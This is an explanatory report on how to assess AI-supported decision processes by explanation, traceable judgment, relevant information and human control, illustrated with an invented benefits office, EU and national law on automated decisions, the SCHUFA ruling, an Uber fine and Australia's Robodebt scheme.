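# Judging AI-supported decision processes by explanation, traceable judgment, relevant information and human control

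## What is judged when a decision process is judged

A decision is AI-supported when a system's score, ranking, recommendation or text shapes the result, whether or not a person signs it. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about applicants, hospitals about which patients need attention first, and welfare offices about whose payments to stop. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction where risk assessment tools inform judges' pretrial decisions about defendants.

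The decision process covers everything from the choice of data to the final act and any appeal, including what people do as well as what software does. Judging it means asking whether it is a sound way to reach decisions of this kind, regardless of whether a particular result was right. The four criteria are that the people running the process can explain the result, that someone can later trace the judgment behind it, that the information used was relevant, and that people kept control where it mattered. Nobody designed these criteria as a set, and they fit together less neatly than a checklist suggests. They come from business consulting, administrative law, European technology policy and arms control.

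### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year, of which 800 are irregular, meaning that the claimant is not entitled to the payment. A model flags 1,000 claims, 500 of them correctly. A human reviewer checks each flag before the office stops payment.

Two standard measures describe how well the model does. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Recall is the share of irregular claims that the model flags, here 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. The other 300 irregular claims go through, and 500 people whose claims are in order are sent to the reviewer. A vendor might prefer to quote overall accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly, which is 92%. A model that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy, because 9,200 of the 10,000 claims are in order.

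These figures are the same whatever the reviewer does, but the reviewer's actions matter a great deal to the claimants. The reviewer might approve every flag, or might open each file, ask for the missing document, and clear 400 of the 500 wrong flags while also clearing 50 of the correct ones by mistake.

| | Reviewer approves every flag | Reviewer examines each file |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 1,000 | 550 |
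| Rightly stopped | 500 | 450 |
| Wrongly stopped | 500 | 100 |
| Share of stops that are right | 50% | 82% |
| Share of irregular claims stopped | 62.5% | 56% |

Both columns use the same model, but the process differs, and so does the number of people who wrongly lose their income. Even the fuller table doesn't show whether the 100 people in the second column learn why their money stopped, whether the office could reconstruct the reasoning if one of them appealed, or whether the flag was based on undeclared earnings or on a postcode.

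The model, the single outcome (one claimant's payment stops, rightly or wrongly) and the process can each be good or bad, and one can easily be good while another is bad. If half of the model's flags are correct, a reviewer who approves every flag unread still gets half of them right, but a correct decision in one claimant's case is not evidence that the reviewer was careful.

Real deployments show the same gap between model and process. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool recommending the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the quality of its recommendations hardly mattered. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on students' success. At Georgia State University, by contrast, graduation rates rose by 7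 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, which tested a whole advising protocol built around data. Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat a prediction system as a change of policy and measure its effect on decisions and outcomes, since accuracy on past data is a poor guide to either.

### Why results alone are a poor test

Like the model's accuracy, good results are not enough to show that a decision process is good. One reason is that results also depend on luck. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) gives the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives without an accident. The safe arrival does not make driving a good decision. Specialists in decision analysis, the study of choice under uncertainty, regard this as elementary. Other people tend to agree with it but still judge decisions by their results.

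Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania judged decisions partly by their outcomes. The students read short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all the relevant facts that the physician had, so the death gave them no information about the quality of the decision. Across all the matched cases, decisions with good outcomes were rated 0.70 points higher on average than those with bad outcomes.

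The sample of twenty students was tiny, and each student saw both versions of every case, which let many of them remember and repeat an earlier rating. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. The bias was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Holding that view evidently gives little protection against the bias, so an auditor who wants to read a decision file fairly would do better to have someone remove the result first.

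Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be informative. A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision maker knew. A run of similar decisions can also reveal the true odds, as drawing cards reveals the make-up of an unknown deck. The benefits office stops hundreds of payments a year, so its results should be informative when taken together, even though any single result is not.

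But many of those results are never observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. (In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded true outcome.) *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies with the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and credit. In credit, for example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

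*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes the probability of interest from the one a model learns. Let Y be the true outcome, X the recorded facts about a person and D the earlier human decision, with D = 1 if that decision made the outcome observable. The quantity of interest is P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the facts. A model trained on observed outcomes estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome given the same facts among people selected by the earlier decision. The two can differ widely, and the observed data do not show by how much.

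A real office in the invented office's position could work out that precision was 50%, provided its reviewer checked the 1,000 flagged claims properly. It could not work out recall, because nobody investigates the other 9,000 claims and so nobody would know that 300 of them were irregular. Recall can be calculated as 62.5% here only because the example gives that number. A real office could estimate recall by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. A sample of 300 would turn up about 10 irregular ones, but chance could easily make that 4 or 16, which would put the estimate of recall anywhere from about 51% to 81%.

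Statistical corrections exist, but they have limits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision makers who see things that are not on record, as a judge does in a courtroom. In that case, for particular ways of scoring errors, the method can only narrow the range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The first assumption is hard to justify where experienced people have been using their discretion.

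A decision can also change the outcome it is later judged by. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that we can observe only what followed the decision that was made, not what would have followed the alternatives. When a child welfare agency investigates a family, for example, the investigation itself affects what happens to the family over the next year. Even when results improve across a whole system, the decision process may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reform movements that tend to accompany them.

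Even with complete records, people could still disagree about what counts as correct. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that a model meant to predict crime learns to predict arrests, because crime itself is not measured, and that arrest rates vary strongly by neighbourhood and race. In the benefits office, "irregular" might cover deliberate fraud, a form sent in late and the office's own clerical error. Whoever decides which of these to include determines the figure of 800 and every percentage calculated from it.

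Kirat and colleagues also reproduce a constructed example with two models. One was trained to make the fewest errors on average and is right for 97% of the majority group and 58% of the minority. The other was trained to protect whichever group fares worst and is right for 83% and 82%, respectively. Somebody has to choose between them, because these figures alone don't determine which model is better. An assessor can therefore examine the process by asking who chose and on what grounds.

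### Where the four criteria come from

Decision analysis has the most developed account of what makes a decision good at the time it is made. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and tradeoffs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. The frame defines what is being decided. Alternatives are what the decision maker can do, information is what they know, and values are what they want. Reasoning combines these into a choice, and commitment turns the choice into action.

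A decision is no better than the weakest of its six requirements, so excellent data cannot make up for a badly framed question. If the benefits office needs to know which claimants are not entitled but asks which claims look odd, a more precise model will only find odd claims faster. Spetzler and colleagues count a requirement as fully met once further improvement would not be worth the effort.

Relevance comes almost directly from this framework, in which information is relevant if it is material to choosing among the alternatives, and reliable if it comes from trustworthy and unbiased sources. The framework's idea of sound reasoning, which ends in conclusions that one can state and defend, also anticipates the demand for explanation. But the framework was written for executives deciding on behalf of their own company, and it leaves out the person affected by the decision, who might object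 to it. It also assumes that a human is deciding, so it does not address human control.

The evidence that better processes bring better results is weaker than the framework implies. For *Quality of Decision-Making Processes in Teams*, Schirmer, Fußwinkel and colleagues (2026) asked 461 employees in Germany to recall one team decision and rate both how it was made and how well it succeeded. Process quality strongly predicted success. But the same people gave both ratings from memory, and Baron and Hershey's result suggests that people remember a process more favorably when the outcome was good. The survey cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of better processes on success.

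Administrative law, which governs public authorities, covers what decision analysis omits. In the *Wednesbury* case of 1948, an English court held that an authority must take into account the matters it is bound to consider and disregard irrelevant ones. This report therefore takes relevance to mean that a decision rests on all the facts that matter to it and on none that should not count. Many legal systems add a duty to give reasons. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, requires an authority to set out the main factual and legal grounds of a written decision. The duties support each other, since a court can hardly tell whether an official relied on something irrelevant if the official never had to state the grounds.

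The vocabulary for software is more recent. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and *Ethical and legal issues*, a guide from the EU-funded PANELFIT project, sets out the group's definitions. The group defines traceability as documenting the data, how people gathered and labelled it, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both the technical process and the related human decisions. An explanation should be timely and suited to its audience, whether layperson, regulator or researcher. People should also be able to learn how much the system influences the organisation's decisions.

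Explainability is therefore the degree to which the reasons for an output can be stated in a form that a given audience can understand and use. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the output, and methods for generating explanations differ in whether they give the real ones. Traceability needs a wider definition than the expert group's, which concentrates on the system. Even a perfect log of the model's scores in the benefits office would not show whether the reviewer read the file. Traceability of judgment means being able to reconstruct later who or what judged, on which information, for which reasons and with what effect.

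The criterion of human control has the most distant origin, the debate over autonomous weapons. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to that debate in 2013, and governments took it up in their talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude arrangements in which a soldier simply presses a button whenever prompted by a screen. Theories of what control requires have multiplied since. The working definition is that a person understands enough, and has the time, authority and means, to change the result for good reasons.

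A reviewer who approves every flag has the authority but lacks, or does not use, the other things that human control requires. Human control is needed at critical points, such as stopping someone's income, where an error would be serious or hard to reverse, or where the matter calls for discretion. Steps such as sorting the morning's post do not need it.

### Two kinds of value

People want these four things for two reasons that are often confused. One is the instrumental reason that a process that meets the criteria should make fewer errors. A reviewer who can see why the model flagged a claim may spot that it confused two people with the same name, and an office with good records may notice that the same mistake recurs. These are factual claims that experiments can disprove.

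The other reason concerns the affected person. Someone whose payment stops has an interest in knowing why even if the office was right, because an authority that owes people no explanation is treating them as files to be processed. If the office was wrong, the person also needs the reason in order to contest the decision. A ­payslip can answer "You did not declare earnings in March", but "Your claim was irregular" is too vague to dispute.

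The distinction affects what evidence can settle. If a trial found that reviewers make as many mistakes with explanations as without them, that would defeat the instrumental case for showing explanations to reviewers, but the claimant would still have an interest in receiving one. Equally, a courteous, well-reasoned letter does not make a wrong refusal right, and an office could spend heavily on letters without changing its error rate. Whether the criteria reduce accuracy, and what to do if they do, is a separate dispute.

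### The legal outline in Europe

European law already requires some of this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception permits such decisions, the organisation must provide safeguards, including human intervention, information about how the decision is made and a chance to contest it. A commentary in the National Law Review reports a substantial fine, still open to appeal, for a company whose system cut people off from paid work on an online platform for suspected fraud or low ratings, with no human assessment. It adds that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human intervention. On that reading, whether Article 22 applies to the benefits office depends on whether its reviewer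 assesses each case or routinely approves what the system recommends.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but these do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I; the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The stand-alone fields include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the earlier date applies to a model that helps decide who keeps a welfare benefit. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly,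 but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installs its model in 2026 and leaves the design alone could therefore run it for almost four years before the Act's high-risk duties apply, though the GDPR would apply throughout.

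## Mapping the process and finding where the decision is made

A case can be settled well before anyone signs the decision. When the reviewer in the benefits office approves every flag unread, the flag determines whether a payment stops. The office would probably still name the reviewer as the person who decides, because the reviewer signs every stop order. An essay on military command in E-International Relations (2022) treats decisions as outputs of a process instead of single moments, so software used early on shapes what the commander finally chooses. An assessor therefore has to lay out the whole process before judging any part of it.

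### Drawing the map

The assessor lists every step from data collection to appeal and records who or what acts at each one, what the step can change, and what happens if it goes wrong. The list includes steps that use simple rules as well as those that use machine learning. According to a law-firm comparison on the legal site Mondaq, software that applies fixed thresholds or scoring rubrics can fall under the laws on automated decisions even if nobody would call it AI.

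With a few details added, the map of the invented benefits office might look like this:

| Step | Who or what acts | What it can change | What happens if it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The claimant fills in a form; software adds earnings records | What every later step has to work with | Another person's earnings enter the file |
| Score | The model rates the claim from 0 to 100 | How suspicious the claim looks | A claim in good order gets a high score, or an irregular one a low score |
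| Threshold | Software flags scores of 70 or more; a manager chose 70 | Whether anyone looks at the claim | Irregular claims go through unseen, or reviewers get too many files |
| Ranking | Software puts the highest scores first | When the reviewer opens the file, and how much time is left for it | Files at the bottom get a hurried check |
| Recommendation | Software displays "stop payment" | What the reviewer expects to find | The reviewer looks only for confirmation |
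| Human act | The reviewer stops the payment or clears the flag | Whether the claimant gets the money | Someone entitled to the benefit loses it |
| Notice | Software fills in a standard letter | Whether the claimant learns the reason and the deadline for objecting | The claimant objects too late or not at all |
| Appeal | A second official reopens the case | Whether the office restores the payment | The wrong decision stands |

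The map should name the person who set up each automated step. In this office, a manager may have picked a cutoff of 70 because the reviewers can check only about 1,000 files a year. That is a reasonable way to plan staffing, but it doesn't show how likely a claim with a score of 69 is to be irregular.

Errors can also feed back into later decisions. If the office keeps old flags on file and the model treats them as a warning sign, a claimant whom the reviewer cleared this year is more likely to face another check next year. In its advice on automated selection tools, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) warns tax officials about this kind of loop. It urges them to chart all the possible effects of a selection rule on a person, including indirect ones, and to look hardest for effects that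 repeat.

A map based on the office's manual shows only how the process is meant to work. To see how it works in practice, the assessor can sample closed cases, including some that the model never flagged, and find the last step at which each result could realistically have changed. The assessor can also count how often each step overturns the result of the one before. The reviewer who approves everything overturns the model's flag in none of 1,000 cases, while the reviewer who examines each file does so in 450, even though both could be working from the same manual. Agreement doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer should seldom overturn the flags of a model that is nearly always right. The assessor needs a separate test to tell whether reviewers would catch the model's errors.

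### Cases that no person sees

Of the office's 10,000 claims, 9,000 never reach a reviewer, and the threshold determines which ones. Suppose the office loses a member of staff and raises the threshold to 80, after which the model flags 600 claims, 390 of them correctly. Precision rises from 50% to 65%, and 290 fewer people with claims in good order have to undergo a check, but 410 irregular claims now go through unreviewed, up from 300. Raising the threshold has changed what happens to 400 claims without any reviewer taking part.

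"Quasi-automation" refers to processes in which a person formally decides although software has already settled some or all of the cases. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 and invites eight people to interview. The recruiter can truthfully claim to have chosen all eight, but the ranking excluded the 360 applicants below the top 40 before the recruiter opened a file. Even without a formal cut-off, a recruiter who reads down the list and stops after finding enough good candidates creates one.

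For people whose cases nobody reviews, the default result matters most, so the map should record what happens to a case if nobody intervenes. In the benefits office, these people get their money, so an error usually costs the office rather than the claimant. In the hiring example, they are rejected and will probably never find out that no person read their application.

A threshold based only on suspicion can also miss the cases in which an automatic decision would do the most harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises public bodies to have their systems flag such cases for a person to assess. One example is a surprising or relatively large sum that someone must pay at short notice, which could force them to take steps they cannot undo. The authority also expects a person to assess cases where the public body may have relevant information that the system cannot take into account.

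### When a score is the decision

Under the GDPR, where in the process a decision is made has legal consequences. If Article 22 applies, the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the affected person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

The EU Court of Justice examined what counts as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that gives banks a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade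 secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The judges answered that it could under Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced the score from personal data by solely automated means. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and concluded that the score played a "determining role" and affected the applicant significantly.

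The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision and so would not have to give the applicant information about the logic behind it. The bank might have to give her that information but would generally not have it. An organisation could then avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company, leaving the person affected with nobody to ask about how her score was produced.

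Verfassungsblog (2023) agrees with the ruling that granting or refusing credit is the type of decision Article 22 covers and that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically, but finds it less clear that a score is itself a decision. That depends on how the bank uses the score, and the judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of this. They did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. A low score that leads to refusal 99 times in 100 presumably plays a determining role, but it is hard to be confident that it does at 70 times in 100.

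The ruling means that a process map has to include steps carried out by suppliers. When a supplier calculates a score, that step may legally count as the decision. If so, the supplier needs one of the three legal grounds. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute covered only the use of scores and not their production.

### Risk selection before a human check

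A welfare office or tax authority cannot investigate everyone, so it has to select cases. Ten months after the SCHUFA ruling, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised the Dutch government on when software may make that selection. The regulator had not investigated how the tax administration's tools worked in practice, so it explained the law without ruling on whether anyone had broken it.

It reads "decision" even more broadly than the SCHUFA case required, to include any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The main limit on Article 22 is therefore its requirement that the consequences be significant. Having to supply extra information, undergoing an ordinary, foreseeable check, or facing a greater chance that the authorities will discover a mistake does not normally count as significant. An unannounced home visit that results from automatic selection alone does count.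 Passing a person's risk label to other public bodies, or repeatedly subjecting the same person to intrusive investigations because of one old selection, also readily counts.

On this basis, the authority concludes that public bodies may select cases automatically without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

- They have examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
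- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects, for instance through storage or sharing of the result.
- The person can find out about the selection.

Under the third condition, human intervention has to come after the software has selected the case and before the person feels any consequences. The official must know how the selection rule works and understand how it influences the final decision. Otherwise, the authority regards the result as fully automated even though an official handled the file. The authority also rules out selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because a person who suspected discrimination could not prove it in court.

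The advice then traces Dutch income tax returns through the process. Software applies selection rules to every return, and some of these rules are based on general assumptions, such as that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. Applying the rules is profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. It covers the returns that pass as well as those the software selects, because software that marks 1% of cases as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low risk.

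A return that passes leads to an automatic tax assessment. This is a solely automated decision with legal effects, but the authority does not regard it as based on profiling because it only follows the figures that the taxpayer, bank or employer supplied. Dutch law permits public bodies to make such decisions, and the authority considers the general rules of Dutch administrative law a sufficient safeguard. If the software selects a return, an official checks whether the assumption behind the selection is true of that taxpayer. The resulting assessment falls outside Article 22, provided the official knows how the selection rule works. The authority looks separately at side effects, such as a full audit every year because of one earlier selection.

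A Dutch member of parliament asked whether this advice was more lenient than the SCHUFA ruling. In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), the state secretary for justice and security replied that he saw no sign that it was. He argued that both require human involvement to be meaningful, and that under the ruling a person's final decision can still count as automated if it mainly depends on a score.

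That reading is fair, although it comes from a government that uses such tools itself. The Dutch advice focuses on what the official knows and checks, while the SCHUFA ruling depended on how often the result followed the score. An official who understood the selection rule, studied every file and still agreed with the software 97% of the time would seem to satisfy the advice. The ruling leaves open whether the score would still have a "determining role" in that case.

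### Both tests in the benefits office

If the reviewer approves every flag, the office has made 1,000 solely automated decisions under both tests. Every flag leads to a stopped payment, which is at least as strong a link as the one in the SCHUFA case, and under the Dutch advice there is no meaningful intervention. Contract and consent hardly fit a welfare benefit, so the office would need a law that authorises the practice and protects the claimants.

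If a reviewer examines each file and clears 450 of the 1,000 flags, the flag no longer determines the result, and Article 22 would probably not apply to the stopped payments. Under the Dutch advice, the office would still have to make sure the reviewer understands why the model flags a claim, test the model for discrimination, and tell claimants about the selection no later than when it announces its decision. It would also have to stop people's old flags from carrying over from year to year.

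Now suppose the office keeps its careful reviewer but suspends each payment as soon as the model flags the claim, to avoid paying money it might have to recover. The reviewer still clears 450 flags, but those 450 people have gone without their benefit during the review, including 400 whose claims were in perfect order. The review is as thorough as before, but it now happens after the payment has stopped. If losing a benefit for a few weeks is a significant effect, which is hard to deny for someone who lives on it, each suspension is a solely automated decision.

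The 9,000 unflagged claims resemble the Dutch tax returns that pass. If the office pays what the claimant applied for, the payment is automatic but arguably not based on profiling. That distinction comes from Dutch legislation, so an office in another EU country would have to look for authority in its own law.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a process with much the same order of events. The case started in France, where a human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million for other breaches arising from the complaint.

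The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, as PPC Land reports, and the software deactivated a driver's account when it detected suspected fraud or ratings that were too low. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling based partly on the decision, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to increase the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

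According to the CNIL's summary, the authority applied the conditions of Article 22. It reasoned that the deactivations were automated decisions because no human took part in them, and that they significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through the platform.

Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that its policies provide for human review and let drivers challenge a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after a person had reviewed the case, and it denied ever having automated permanent deactivation. Uber also argued that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

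On permanent deactivation for low ratings, the two sides disagree about what happened, and a court will have to examine the records. On suspected fraud, software makes the initial suspension, by Uber's own account. A driver cleared after three days has still lost three days' income, and by the standard of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's 2024 advice, the human review came too late. Uber's point about brief suspensions therefore helps its case only if a short loss of income is not significant. In that advice, the authority had noted that an Amsterdam appeal court, in 2023 rulings on Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, gave weight to effects on drivers' income and to the repetition of such decisions. The figure of 126 is a poor measure of the scale of the case, because it covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud.

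Uber said it would appeal. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn such large fines after years of proceedings. The amount may therefore change, but the lesson for anyone who runs such a process is still that a good appeals procedure does not make up for an automatic first step that already cuts off people's income.

### Where other laws draw the line

Lawmakers elsewhere have chosen different points at which human involvement takes a decision outside the rules, or have dropped the requirement for many decisions. By November 2026, the position was as follows:

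| Law | Status | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force; proposal to amend it under discussion | Restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Enacted; regulator consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026 | Allows fully automated decisions more widely, except with specially protected data |
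| Legislative Decree 179, Article 41 (Italy) | In force since 23 October 2026 | Requires a human decision on hiring, dismissal and other employment matters, but not in candidate selection |
| Privacy regulations on automated decision-making (California) | Requirements due in 2027 | Cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) and Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Requirements due in 2027 | Can cover decisions that a system materially influences, even with genuine human review |

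The British law is the most permissive of these. According to *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), a note by the law firm Dechert, the Act allows many decisions to be made without human involvement, with an exception for special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, is more cautious in its draft guidance for recruitment. It expects employers to be careful about letting software make final decisions, to check for bias every month, and to tell applicants that they can ask for human review. Much of the protection that the EU provides before a decision thus comes after it in the UK.

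According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), Italy's new decree requires a person to decide effectively and independently on hiring, dismissal, disciplinary measures and performance assessments. Employees cannot waive this protection, and a dismissal that breaches it is void. But the requirement does not apply to the earlier step of candidate selection, even if that step ends someone's application. In the hiring example above, it would protect the eight people the recruiter interviews but none of the 360 whose applications nobody read. Those applicants would have to rely on the GDPR, whose preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 addresses.

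American states differ on whether human involvement takes a system outside the rules. In California, it does so only if the person reviews the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. Mondaq concludes that this has much the same effect as the GDPR in practice, and adds that a reviewer who never departs from the system's recommendation may look like a rubber stamp. Colorado and Connecticut go further, because even independent human review does not necessarily exempt a system whose output materially influences the decision or is a substantial factor in it. Such a test would cover the benefits office with either kind of reviewer, since the model determines whose file gets opened. All three laws have exceptions, and no regulator has yet shown how it will enforce the new requirements.

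The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank now has to show why a human loan officer would not suffice, so the change could make it much easier for the bank to automate refusals.

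Member state governments seem unwilling to accept this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that the change to Article 22 had disappeared from their first compromise text. They agreed a negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists no change to Article 22 among the GDPR changes in its summary of that position. Two committees of the European Parliament have adopted a draft report, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until those negotiations produce a new law, organisations have to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

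## Checking that the right information was used

Once the process map shows where the decision is made, an assessor can check relevance by asking four questions about each input.

| Question | How the benefits office could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the input bear on the question the office has to decide? | A claim gets a higher score because the claimant has moved house twice |
| May the office use it? | The file contains notes that a clinic took for treatment |
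| Is it accurate and current for this person? | The register still lists a job that ended in March |
| Is anything decisive missing? | Nobody asked for the letter that ended the job |

### Why good predictors can be irrelevant

Suppose 2,000 of the office's 10,000 claims come from one district, and 240 of them, or 12%, are irregular. Elsewhere the figure is 560 out of 8,000, or 7%. The postcode helps predict irregularity, and a model trained on past claims would probably pick it up. But 1,760 of the district's claims are in order, and nobody can tell which ones from the postcode. Entitlement depends on things like earnings and savings, so a reviewer who stopped a payment partly because of the postcode would be penalising the claimant for the neighbours' mistakes.

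The postcode might still be defensible as a reason to open a file, because a statistical pattern is relevant to deciding where to look. Deciding who is entitled is a separate question, so an assessor has to check the same input separately at each step. Discrimination law can rule out an input at either step, however well it predicts.

Deleting a forbidden input may not remove its influence, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry much of the same information. If most people in a district are immigrants, a model that uses postcodes can treat immigrants differently without any record of where they were born. Deleting the country of birth would then change little, and it would make the difference in treatment harder to detect. An analyst can check for proxies by testing how well the remaining inputs predict the forbidden one.

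Irrelevance can also come in through the target, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. The target may be only a substitute for what they want to know, as arrests are for unmeasured crime. In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined American software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score.

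More accurate predictions would not have solved this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives €10,000 of care a year and the other, who lives far from a hospital, receives €6,000. A model that predicted costs perfectly would still rank the first patient well above the second. An assessor should therefore ask, before looking at the inputs, how the target is defined and then who would lose out if the model predicted it perfectly.

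### Robodebt

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian programme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The central error was in a division and did not involve machine learning.

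The benefits agency compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain. According to the royal commission's account, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the agency generally divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review if the person agreed with that figure, did not explain the difference or did not respond. But entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

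In an invented case, a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She correctly declares no income for the second half of the year. Her employer correctly reports A$26,000 but gives the whole year as the period of employment. Averaging spreads that total over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have A$13,000 of undeclared income from the months when she was on benefit and earned nothing.

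Suppose her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would lose half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the agency would calculate a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

If the employer had given the date she lost her job, the agency would have divided A$26,000 by 13 and found no earnings in the months on benefit. Averaging also gives the right answer for people whose pay never varies. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

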